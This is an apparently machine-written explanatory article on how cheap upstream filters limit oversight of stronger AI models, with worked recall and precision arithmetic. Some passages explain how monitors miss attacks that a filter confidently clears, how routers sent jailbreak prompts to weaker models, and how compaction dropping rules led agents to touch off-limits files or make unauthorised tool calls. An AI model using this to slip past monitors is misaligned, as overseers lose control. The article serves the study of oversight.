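# How weak upstream filters affect the alignment and oversight of stronger AI models

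## What an upstream filter is and where one is used

An upstream filter is a component that decides which inputs, or which parts of them, reach a stronger AI model that takes more compute to run. Search assistants use one to pick documents, monitoring systems use one to pick out suspicious messages, and some services use one to choose which model handles a request. The strong model answers, ranks or judges whatever the filter passes on, and normally doesn't receive the rest.

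One example is a research assistant that relies on a search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, about 5,200 words long on average, and 830 hard questions that the collection can answer. A language model works on each question with a search tool that returns five documents per query, each cut to its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the document that answers the question ranks sixth, the model reads five others that look relevant, and nothing in them indicates that a better one was left out. The model may find it by searching again in different words. If it doesn't, it answers from the five documents or from memory, and the user gets a fluent reply that cites real pages.

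Near misses like this are common. A retriever is the search component that picks documents for a model to read. The best one in the study ranked 18.5% of the answer-bearing documents in its top five and 55.8% in its top hundred, so more than a third ranked between sixth and hundredth. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 93.5% of the questions when given all the supporting documents, and 14.6% with a simple word-matching retriever. The models in that study are old now, but the search tool has changed less. *HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a newer agent whose search still returns five documents per query. The agent can open a document in full only if a search has already returned it.

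### Why put a cheap stage first

Filters are used because reading everything is expensive. Reading Chen and colleagues' whole collection would mean some 519 million words for each question. Even one long document is expensive to read in full. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about long PDFs and found that reading every page cost about ten times as much as retrieving three. Reading every page raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.3 points for the three strongest of nine models but lowered it for five of the other six, so filtering made those five more accurate as well as cheaper to run.

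Monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Their alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal states instead of its text. The model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. It ran at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model monitor.

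Requests also differ in difficulty. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) found that a small model solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per query. At the top of that range, where the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large one 100, sending a hundred problems to the large model costs 10,000 units. Trying the small model on all of them and sending only its 22 failures to the large one costs 2,300, provided that something can identify those failures.

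The design is older than language models. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) searched photographs for faces by sliding a small window across them. One test set had 507 faces among 75 million windows. They ran 38 classifiers of increasing complexity in sequence, called a cascade, and discarded a window as soon as one classifier rejected it. The full detector had over 6,000 features, but the average window needed only about ten. The first classifier used two features and was tuned to keep every face in the validation data, which meant letting through 40% of everything else. Later classifiers were trained only on windows that had passed the earlier ones. An earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues also used a fast, rough network to find candidates for a slower one. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and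 a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, recommends cascades wherever the items sought are rare, including in database retrieval.

Recommender systems adopted a similar structure. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) describes how large platforms such as YouTube use several computationally light "nominators" to assemble a short list, called the candidate set, from which a slower ranker chooses. The paper divides the system's total shortfall into the loss that occurs when the best item never reaches the ranker and the loss that occurs when the ranker passes over the best item it received.

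### Recall, precision and the rest

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate of harmful messages is then one in ten thousand. A filter gives each message a score and flags those above some threshold. If it flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages, its recall is 90% and its false negative rate is 10%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless messages, its false positive rate is 1%, which comes to about 10,000 messages a day. The strong model then has to review roughly 10,090 messages, so the escalation rate, the share of all traffic that the filter sends to the strong model, is about 1%. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is less than 1%.

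A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed messages but also escalate many more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm and on what comes after the filter. Viola and Jones could accept many false positives at their first stage because 37 more stages would remove them, and they named the false negative rate as the key measure. Kramár and colleagues were setting the threshold for a probe that might have to be used alone, and they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

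A retriever returns a fixed number of top-ranked results instead of every result that scores above a threshold. Recall at 5 is the share of the needed documents that appear in the first five results.

### Four jobs, and what a mistake looks like

The most familiar filter is the retriever in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents that the retriever has picked. Some retrievers match words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar lists. The system can compute the lists for all its documents in advance, so a search only has to compare the query's list with the stored ones, often by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, BM25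 put 1.4% of the documents containing the answer in its top five, compared with 18.5% for the best embedding model.

Even current models do much worse when retrieval misses a page they need. Sourati and colleagues compared answers from three retrieved pages with answers from exactly the right pages. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models scored only 2 to 4 points lower with the retrieved pages when those included everything needed, but 35 to 39 points lower when a needed page was missing.

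Models often answer even when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, especially if the text is nearly right. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages that were accurate but too general, such as a page naming hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. One model with seven billion parameters chose "not enough information" on 84% of questions when the page named neither the disease nor its family, but on only 55% when it named the family. Across three small models, about half of the extra answers were wrong, and explicitly instructing the models to abstain did not eliminate the problem. Larger models are not obviously better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises evidence that they tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text is insufficient,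 although they are also often right from memory. By contrast, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that a poor document collection made models search far more but left them comparatively good at recognising unanswerable questions. If that holds generally, retrievers that return nearly right text are more of a concern than those that return clearly poor text.

A summariser condenses material so that the strong model doesn't have to read all of it. Agents that work for hours depend on context compaction, in which a summary replaces the record of the session when it grows too long. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build, yet benchmark scores hardly changed. When a rule is dropped,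 the model works from a coherent summary with no trace of it, and can build the requested feature but also change a file that was supposed to be off limits. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes more serious possible consequences, such as unauthorised tool calls and the disclosure of withheld information.

Classifiers and activation probes flag items for review. The simplest probe multiplies the model's internal state at each token by a learned list of weights and averages the results into one score. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass as harmless, prompts above the upper threshold count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. When a filter like this misses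 an attack, the reviewing model never receives it, and the system responds to the attacker as it would to any other user. A false alarm leaves a trace because it causes an unnecessary review or blocks an innocent user's request.

Some monitors judge an agent from evidence that another component has selected. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found that between a fifth and just over a quarter of these monitors' failures happened because the selection step left out evidence. In the rest, the monitor had the evidence but misjudged it, so better filtering would not have fixed most of the failures.

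A router chooses which model gets a request before any model has answered, whereas a cascade of language models tries the cheap one first and escalates if its answer scores badly. If the router sends a hard question to the cheap model, the user gets a worse answer with no sign that a better one was available. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models, with the odds set to match the router's total cost. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never rose above 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because of how developers score routers. The strong model's advantage is greatest on moderately hard questions, since both models tend to fail on the hardest ones, so a router that maximises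 accuracy per dollar gains little by escalating the hardest questions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that routers picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

### Dropping an item and rewriting it

Retrievers, classifiers and routers mostly pass an item whole or drop it whole, while summarisers shorten or rewrite it. This makes summarisers harder to audit. If a retriever drops a document, the remaining documents are unchanged, and an auditor can compare the input and output lists. A summary has no such list, and it can cover every topic in the source but leave out an "except" clause that applied to one of them.

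Many systems both drop documents and shorten the ones they keep. Chen and colleagues' search tool keeps only the five top-ranked documents and cuts each to its opening. For 86.5% of questions, the answer appeared in the opening of at least one document that contained it. For the rest, the answer would have been cut off even with a perfect ranking. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open documents in full, its accuracy with the best retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

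Quoting text word for word partly prevents the losses that rewriting causes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds an agent, distinguishes free-form summaries, which lose constraints, from summaries that quote the constraints exactly and paraphrase the rest. Saving the full text seems to help less than one would expect. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that writing the original record to a file did not consistently beat ordinary summarising, presumably because an agent won't search the file without some sign that the summary left something out.

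### Alignment claims and oversight claims

An alignment claim is about how the strong model behaves on the inputs it receives, such as whether it refuses to help with a break-in or keeps to the user's instructions. An oversight claim is about the share of harmful items that a reviewing system catches. The first is measured over the inputs the model receives and the second over all harmful items, so a filter affects them differently.

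A claim about a model's alignment can be true but irrelevant when a filter changes what reaches the model. The coding agent whose summary lost a prohibition may follow every instruction it receives and still do what the user forbade. Routing can cause the same problem. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some routers sent jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models. The strong model's record of refusing such prompts does not cover those sent to other models.

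An oversight system's recall is the share of all harmful items that it catches, including those the filter dismissed. In the example of the million messages, a reviewer that correctly judges all 90 harmful messages it receives has no misses in its log, but the system as a whole has caught only 90 out of 100. Estimating recall only from the items the filter flagged produces an error called verification bias, which can't be detected from the log alone.

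Neither problem is inevitable. When the three retrieved pages held everything needed, the strongest models in Sourati and colleagues' test did almost as well as they did with perfect evidence, so a claim about how they answer with perfect evidence would have held almost as well with the retrieved pages. The question is which alignment and oversight claims still hold when a filter comes first, and how much weaker each becomes.

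## What the arithmetic of two stages implies

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter passes 100,000 to a reviewing model, including 800 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 760 of those. The reviewer's recall is 760 out of 800, or 95%, on the conversations it receives, but the whole system's recall is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only the 800 it receives, so improving the reviewer cannot raise the system's recall above 80%.

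The rule behind these numbers is:

system recall = filter recall × the reviewer's recall on the harmful items it receives

In the example, the system's recall is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the system's recall can't exceed the filter's. This holds whether or not the two stages make related mistakes, because the second factor covers only items the filter passed. The calculation goes wrong if that factor comes from a separate test in which the reviewer read a different mix of items.

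Effort therefore tends to add more catches at the first stage. Halving the reviewer's misses, from 40 to 20, adds 20 catches. Halving the filter's misses, from 200 to 100, adds 95 if the reviewer does as well on the newly passed conversations as on the others. Losses also compound along a chain. If each classifier keeps 99% of the faces reaching it, 38 in a row, the number in Viola and Jones's detector, would keep only 68%.

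### The ceiling in search and recommendation

A reranker, which reorders the results of a search that uses less compute, has the same limit. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on assistants that search a user's earlier sessions, proves this by noting that the final list is a subset of the candidate set, so it can't contain more of the relevant sessions.

Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, extends this to scores that depend on order. The usual one, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives a relevant item less credit the lower it ranks. A single relevant item scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. A perfect reranker puts every relevant item it receives at the top. If each user has one relevant item, it scores 1 for every user whose item reached it and 0 for everyone else, so the average score can't exceed the share of users whose item got through. For films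 on Amazon, the first stage put the right item among its 100 candidates for 2.95% of users, so no reranker working from those candidates can average more than 0.0295.

The limit depends on what the strong model reads. If a retriever returns 100 items but the reranker's prompt has room for only 30, the relevant figure is recall at 30.

Some published tests did not show this ceiling because the right item was placed among the candidates by hand. When Wang used a real retriever instead, the language-model rerankers' scores fell by 92 to 95% on three Amazon datasets. The rerankers also performed poorly on the one dataset with enough successful retrievals to judge them, where each achieved less than 16% of the highest score its candidates allowed. None of the models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, significantly beat a low-compute method that recommends whatever similar users chose.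 Adding a text-based retriever raised recall on that dataset but not the final score. Retrieval recall at 100 was only 2 to 19% across the study's eight datasets, and Wang does not extend the conclusions to production systems with higher recall.

A longer candidate list raises the ceiling but gives the strong model more work. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) trained a retriever for indirect queries and tested it on four tasks. On the mathematics task, 41% of the right documents were in the top 100 and 87% were in the top 1,000. On the other three, the ranges were 31–44% and 51–75%. A strong model would have to consider ten times as many documents to roughly double its ceiling, and it might not make good use of them. Reordering the top 100 with a 27-billion-parameter language model raised the final score on one task from 0.187 to 0.281, but one of the two reordering methods lowered the score on another task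 from 0.211 to 0.080.

### What removing the filter would gain

Removing the filter may raise recall by less than the 19-point gap between the reviewer's 95% and the system's 76%. Recall would rise by the full 19 points, or 190 catches, if the reviewer caught 95% of the 200 conversations the filter dropped. But the filter may well have dropped them because they were hard to recognise, and what makes a conversation hard for the filter may make it hard for the reviewer too. If the reviewer caught only 60% of them, removing the filter would gain 120 catches.

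| Reviewer's recall on the 200 dropped conversations | Catches gained by removing the filter | System recall without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 95% |
| 60% | 120 | 88% |
| 0% | 0 | 76% |

In the middle row, the filter lowers recall by 12 points, and the reviewer's true recall over all harmful conversations is 88%. The 95% in its log is correct for the conversations it received but too high for the rest. If the reviewer would miss every harmful conversation that the filter drops, as in the bottom row, the filter does not lower recall, and it reduces the reading by nine-tenths.

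Medical statisticians know this problem from diagnostic tests done in sequence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second test's recall is higher among people who tested positive on the first and lower among those who tested negative. The 95% and 60% figures are an example of this.

When each stage is tested separately, combining their recalls requires a correction. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the recall of two tests in series as the product of their separate recalls plus a covariance, which measures how far they succeed and fail together. In the middle row, the product is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704 and the covariance is 0.056, so the system's recall is 0.76. A developer who only multiplied the separate recalls would underestimate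 the system's recall by nearly 6 points. Using the reviewer's log to estimate its general recall would give a figure 7 points too high.

The assumption of independence can fail badly. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test flagged 9 of 10 cancers. If the second had been independent of the first, a patient with cancer would have had a 99% chance of at least one positive result. The second test missed the same cancer as the first, so recall stayed at 90%, while the repeat added 48 false alarms among 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to measure recall well (the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%), but the example shows how a second test can fail to help when it misses the same cases as the first. Sending a filter's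 rejects to a second model with the same blind spots would similarly add false alarms and recover little of what the filter missed.

### Precision and shared mistakes

What a cascade offers in return for lost recall, apart from lower cost, is precision. The likelihood ratio of a stage is its recall divided by its false positive rate, or how many times likelier it is to flag a harmful item than a harmless one. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged item is harmful:

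odds after both stages = odds before × filter's ratio × reviewer's ratio

The reviewer's ratio must be measured on the conversations that the filter passes on to it. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999. The filter flags 80% of the harmful conversations and about 10% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 8, which brings the odds to 1 to 124. If the reviewer then flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, its ratio is 95. The system ends with 760 correct flags and 992 false ones, a precision of 43%.

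Without the filter, a reviewer with the same 1% false positive rate on all harmless traffic would raise 9,990 false alarms and make 880 catches, for a precision of 8%. Adding the filter would remove nine-tenths of those false alarms but lose 120 catches. That could easily be a good trade if people have to follow up every flag. But if the reviewer's false alarms all fall on conversations that the filter also flags, the filter removes none of them.

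In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to software that attacks a model and then scores whether each attack succeeded. They assume that 5% of attacks succeed, and that a simple scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Only 14% of the scorer's flags are then correct. Adding a judge that accepts 85% of real successes and 10% of false alarms raises precision to 57% and lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%, if the scorer and judge err independently. These figures are assumed or calculated, not measured.

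Shared mistakes quickly undo the gain from a second stage. If the judge automatically repeats 60% of the scorer's false alarms and assesses the rest independently, it accepts 64% of all the false alarms. Its likelihood ratio drops from 8.5 to 1.3, and precision drops to 17%. Noumi and colleagues say that when the overlap is complete, the ratio falls to exactly 1 and the second stage adds nothing. That is right if the judge copies the scorer on every item. If it repeats every false alarm but still rejects 15% of the real successes, the ratio is 0.85, and precision is slightly lower than with the scorer alone.

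There is a fair amount of evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

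A different kind of first stage does not necessarily help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared activation probes with text judgments on the same claims, using 15 open-weight models. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as those of the text judgments, and harder to detect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two inexpensive models that grade work against a rubric. Language-model judges repeated nearly all of one model's confident errors, and cascading brought only small gains.

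None of this settles how much a crude filter's errors overlap with those of a much stronger reviewer. Since agreement in error rises with accuracy, they may overlap less than the errors of two frontier models. For a given filter, less overlap would improve precision, because the reviewer would correct more of the filter's false alarms. But the filter would also reduce recall more, because the reviewer could have caught more of what it dropped. In the example, the number of catches lost to the filter would be closer to 190 than to 120.

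### Clearing, flagging and escalating

The filter described so far can only drop an item or pass it on. Kramár and colleagues built a probe with two thresholds that can also flag a prompt as an attack by itself, and it escalates only prompts that score between the thresholds. Under a similar rule in diagnostic testing, which Fanshawe and colleagues list as "believe the extreme," doctors perform the second test only when the first is indeterminate.

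Under this rule, the strong model can no longer lose harmful items that the filter flags, and it can still catch those that the filter escalates. The system misses only the harmful items that the filter clears and those that the strong model fails to catch. Because the strong model never sees the cleared items, the ceiling on recall is one minus the share of harmful items that the filter clears. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful conversations, a filter clears 50, flags 600 and escalates 350, and the strong model catches 315 of the 350. The system's recall is 91.5% and its ceiling is 95%. Lowering the bottom threshold raises the ceiling and sends more traffic to the strong model, while moving the top threshold does not change the ceiling.

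A cascade of this kind can also catch more than the strong model would alone, because the filter may flag some items that the strong model would miss. Suppose the strong model, reading everything, would catch 528 of the 600 conversations that the filter flags, the same 315 of the 350 in the middle, and 30 of the 50 that the filter clears. It would catch 873 in total, against 915 for the cascade, which gains 72 from the filter's flags and loses the 30 that the filter clears. If the strong model judges each item separately, a filter that can only clear or escalate cannot increase the number caught, because the strong model would have caught all of those items anyway. Such a filter can still lower the overall error rate by removing false alarms.

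The middle group doesn't affect the comparison because the strong model decides those items either way. The cascade therefore has the lower error rate exactly when the filter makes fewer mistakes on the items it decides itself than the strong model would. *Gatekeeper* (2025) assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, plus others, so the best possible cascade can only match the large model.

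Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the ideal rule is to escalate an item only when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. If the first model has a 90% chance of being right and the second 80%, escalating makes a correct answer less likely, even if the call costs nothing. This would explain why the error rate of Kramár and colleagues' cascade rose when they escalated more than the optimal share, although their error bars were wide.

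A working system can't apply the ideal rule directly, because it doesn't know the second model's chance of success without running it. Most use the first model's confidence alone. That works well when the second model is about equally reliable on everything, and Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which it can fail:

- The second model is a specialist. The first model's uncertainty then sends it items outside its speciality, where it may do worse than the first.
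- Some labels are effectively random. Both models do no better than chance on those items, so escalation costs money and gains nothing.
- The data have changed since training, and the first model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

For a monitor, the filter's confident errors are the most worrying. An attacker who finds wording that the filter confidently scores as harmless will get the prompt cleared, however good the strong model is at recognising such wording.

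When harm is rare, a cascade can also meet some error guarantees without catching any of it, so a useful bound for oversight has to apply to the harmful items separately. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) calls a rule safe if the probability that the small model keeps an item instead of passing it on, and gets it wrong, is at most some small number ε. The cascade's error rate is then at most ε above the strong model's, because the only additional errors come from items that the small model kept. The opening example's filter wrongly drops 200 conversations in a million, so it meets this condition with an ε of 0.02%. But a filter that dropped every conversation would meet it with an ε of 0.1%, because only 0.1% of conversations are harmful.

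### When the strong model is right and the system still fails

Recall treats every item as either relevant or not. Hron and colleagues analyse the more general case in which items have different values. Each of several nominators proposes one item from its own pool, and a ranker picks one of the proposals. Regret is the reward of the best item available minus the reward of the item the system chose, added up over time. This is the shortfall that they divide between the two stages:

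two-stage regret = nominator regret + ranker regret

If the best item is worth 1.0, the best proposal 0.6 and the ranker's choice 0.5, the total regret is 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from the nominators (1.0 − 0.6) and 0.1 from the ranker (0.6 − 0.5).

Their Proposition 1 concerns rankers with a proven upper limit on regret. For some standard learning algorithms, this limit holds even when an adversary decides what the ranker sees next after watching its earlier choices. Nominators can do nothing worse to the ranker than such an adversary could, so the limit on ranker regret still holds in the two-stage system, and the ranker needs no special training. But its regret is now measured only against the other nominated candidates, so a ranker that picks the least bad of several bad candidates has zero regret.

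The two-stage model is probably the clearest illustration of how an alignment claim can remain true but no longer be useful. The ranker stands for a strong model, and the guarantee stands for a claim that the strong model does nearly the best thing possible with whatever it receives. In the most favourable case, described by Proposition 1, the claim holds for every possible filter, including a hostile one. Even then, it doesn't limit the system's total loss, because it doesn't cover the nominators' part. Real alignment claims are weaker because they rest on tests with particular inputs, and a filter may change the inputs enough to change the model's behaviour. The two-stage model leaves out that problem to isolate the loss that remains when the strong model does everything right.

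Proposition 2 shows that this loss can be large and permanent. Hron and colleagues considered two common ways to train nominators independently. One trains each nominator on feedback about every item, and the other trains it only on feedback about items in its own pool. For each method, they constructed a case where it fails and the other succeeds.

The first case has three items, worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator can propose only the first item. The second nominator chooses between the other two, but its input includes only two of the three features that determine an item's value. In those two features, the first item is the exact opposite of the third. If the second nominator is trained on all three items, it can't fit both the first and the third. It predicts 0.375 for the third item and 0.5 for the second, so it always proposes the second. The ranker correctly picks 0.5 over 0.25,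 and the system loses half the available reward in every round, no matter how much data it collects. Picking one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average. Training the second nominator only on its own two items eliminates the loss.

In the other case, which has four items, a nominator trained on its own pool proposes the least valuable item, worth about 0.17, while one trained on everything proposes the best. The formal result is that regret can keep growing in proportion to time, as it does for a system that chooses at random. The paper acknowledges that its examples are deliberately unfavourable, and designers can usually choose the pools themselves. Still, neither standard training method guarantees that the ranker will receive something worth choosing.

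*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), a later paper, considers choosing a first stage, the candidate generator, by a score that ignores what the ranker can do with the candidates. Whenever such a score rules out at least one generator, there is some problem in which the rejected generator was the right choice and the system loses the entire reward at stake. Chapagain does not claim that every simpler score must fail. Filter recall can also mislead, although it can't lead to a loss that extreme in every setting. The right measure of a first stage is the result it makes possible at the second. A filter that passes 850 harmful conversations looks better than one that passes 800, but if the reviewer recognises only 720 of the 850, the system catches 40 fewer than it did with the filter that passed 800.

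The experiments by Hron and colleagues are more encouraging than their theory. They used simulated data and Amazon product data, with 2 to 20 nominators that each had access to only some of the ranker's features. The two-stage systems did significantly better than single-stage systems limited to the nominators' features, because the ranker could use its additional features to choose among the proposals. On the Amazon data, most of the regret came from the nominators when there were few of them. As their number grew, total regret fell and the ranker came to account for most of it.

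Part of the explanation is simple probability. About 10% of the Amazon items earned the full reward, so ten nominators choosing at random from separate pools would include at least one of them 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two would do so 19% of the time, and twenty 88%. When good items are this common, even nominators that choose at random are adequate if there are enough of them. If only one item in a thousand earned the full reward, ten random nominators would include one about 1% of the time.

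Training the nominators jointly can also help. Hron and colleagues compared joint training, in which each nominator learned which items to specialise in, with assigning item pools at random. Joint training improved precision and recall in most settings, though not with the smallest training sets. They did not test it on a production system.

Misses matter less in recommendation than in monitoring, because one good item can replace another, while catching one attack doesn't make up for missing a different one. Additional filters help a monitor only if they flag different items. Two filters that each have 80% recall and miss items independently would together pass 96% of the harmful conversations to the reviewer. If they miss the same 20%, they pass 80%, the same as one filter would.

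## What a cheap filter cannot represent or compute

More training can raise a filter's recall, but its design can set a limit that training won't remove. Researchers have studied such limits most closely in embedding retrievers. These retrievers compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each document in advance, so the same vector has to serve every later query, including queries whose relevant documents form a group nobody expected.

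### Four documents, two numbers each

To score a document, the filter multiplies each number in the document's vector by the matching number in the query's vector and adds the results. The scores form a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. If the vectors have d numbers, every row is a weighted sum of the same d basic rows. The first basic row lists every document's first number, the second lists every document's second number, and so on, and the weights are the query's own numbers. The table's rank, which is the smallest number of basic rows that can produce it this way, is therefore at most d. This limit holds however many queries there are, so some combinations of high and low scores never occur.

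Suppose d is 2 and there are four documents, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). Their scores for a query (x, y) are x, y, −x and −y.

| Query | A | B | C | D | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | A, B |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | B, C |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | C, D |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | D, A |

No query can rank A and C as the top two. Their scores always add up to zero, and so do the scores of B and D, so A and C can't both score higher than B and D. If A and C are the two documents that answer someone's question, a search that returns two results will miss at least one of them. Improving the query encoder, the model that turns a query into a vector, can't fix this.

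Moving the documents helps a little. With A, B and C at the corners of a triangle and D in the middle, each of the six pairs has a query that returns it. With five documents, no arrangement works, because if you join every pair of five points on paper with straight lines, two of the lines will always cross. If the line from A to C crosses the line from B to D, the score at the crossing point lies between A's and C's, and also between B's and D's, so A and C can't both outscore B and D.

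### How long the vectors need to be

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) applied results of this kind to search. Its first version, from August 2025, used sign rank, which is defined on a table that marks each relevant pair of query and document with +1 and each irrelevant pair with −1. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table of scores with the same pattern of signs. The shortest vectors that can rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query have a length equal to the sign rank or one less. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed length there is some pattern that the vectors can't represent.

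The proof is correct, but it gives little reason to worry about large collections. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in reply that if no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. If each query has two relevant documents, for example, five numbers per embedding are enough for a billion documents.

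The construction gives document number t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). A query's vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and each document's score is the value of that polynomial at t. For example, the polynomial −(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5) retrieves documents 2 and 5, because it is positive at 2 and 5 and negative at every other whole number.

This construction requires very precise scores. Nearly all embedding models scale their vectors to length 1, which makes the differences between scores tiny. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for pairs among 50,000 documents, the construction guarantees a difference of only about 10⁻²⁰. Since 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits, a rounding error or a slight rewording would scramble the results.

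Weller and colleagues have since moved sign rank to an appendix and replaced it with a bound that requires a margin. Vectors of length 1 have margin m if every relevant document scores at least m and every irrelevant one at most −m. If two queries have different answers, some document scores at least m for one query and at most −m for the other, so the two query vectors must be at least 2m apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit in d dimensions:

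number of different answer sets ≤ (1 + 1/m)^d

Returning any set of 100 documents from 50,000 at a margin of 0.05 takes at least 236 numbers per vector. Returning any set of 1,000 from a million at a margin of 0.016 takes at least about 1,900. Current models typically use between 768 and 4,096, so this bound matters mainly for queries with very long lists of answers. Vectors that meet the bound may still be too short.

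Bangachev and colleagues supplied the missing guarantee while trying to explain how models with about a thousand numbers per vector can search billions of documents so well. Suppose every document gets its own coordinate, and a query puts equal weight on the coordinates of its k relevant documents. After the query is scaled to unit length, the relevant documents score 1/√k and the rest score 0. When k is 2, the relevant documents score about 0.71. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, show that no arrangement can guarantee a much wider gap in a large collection.

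These vectors have as many dimensions as the collection has documents, which is impractical. But Bangachev and colleagues prove that randomly compressing the document vectors keeps nearly the whole gap, because suitable query vectors still exist afterwards. The number of dimensions needed is proportional to k × log n, where n is the number of documents, so going from a million documents to a trillion only doubles it. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better when every set of k documents must be retrievable.

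This explains how short vectors can work, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular search product's vectors are long enough, because the formula leaves out a constant factor. It also assumes that whoever chooses the vectors already knows the right answers, whereas a real encoder has to work out the vectors from text.

Even without text, the number of documents that vectors can handle depends on the training method. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, adding documents until the training failed. Vectors of 12 numbers were enough for all pairs of 46 documents. They fitted a curve to their results and extrapolated that 1,024 numbers would handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 about 250 million. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective, the sigmoid loss, which treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no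 question. With this objective, the vectors needed close to the theoretical minimum of five numbers, almost regardless of how many documents there were, and the margins were larger. The extrapolated curve therefore reflects one training method more than the capacity of vectors in general.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models on queries that combine the same documents in many ways. It has 50,000 short profiles listing what people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. All the answers come from 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

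Most of the retrievers tested use a single vector per text. The tests also included BM25, a word-matching formula, and a multi-vector model. A multi-vector model keeps a vector for every token, matches each query token to the most similar document token, and combines the best matches into a score.

| Retriever | Type | Recall at 100, all 50,000 profiles | Recall at 2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
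| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | Single-vector | 18.9% | 54.3% |
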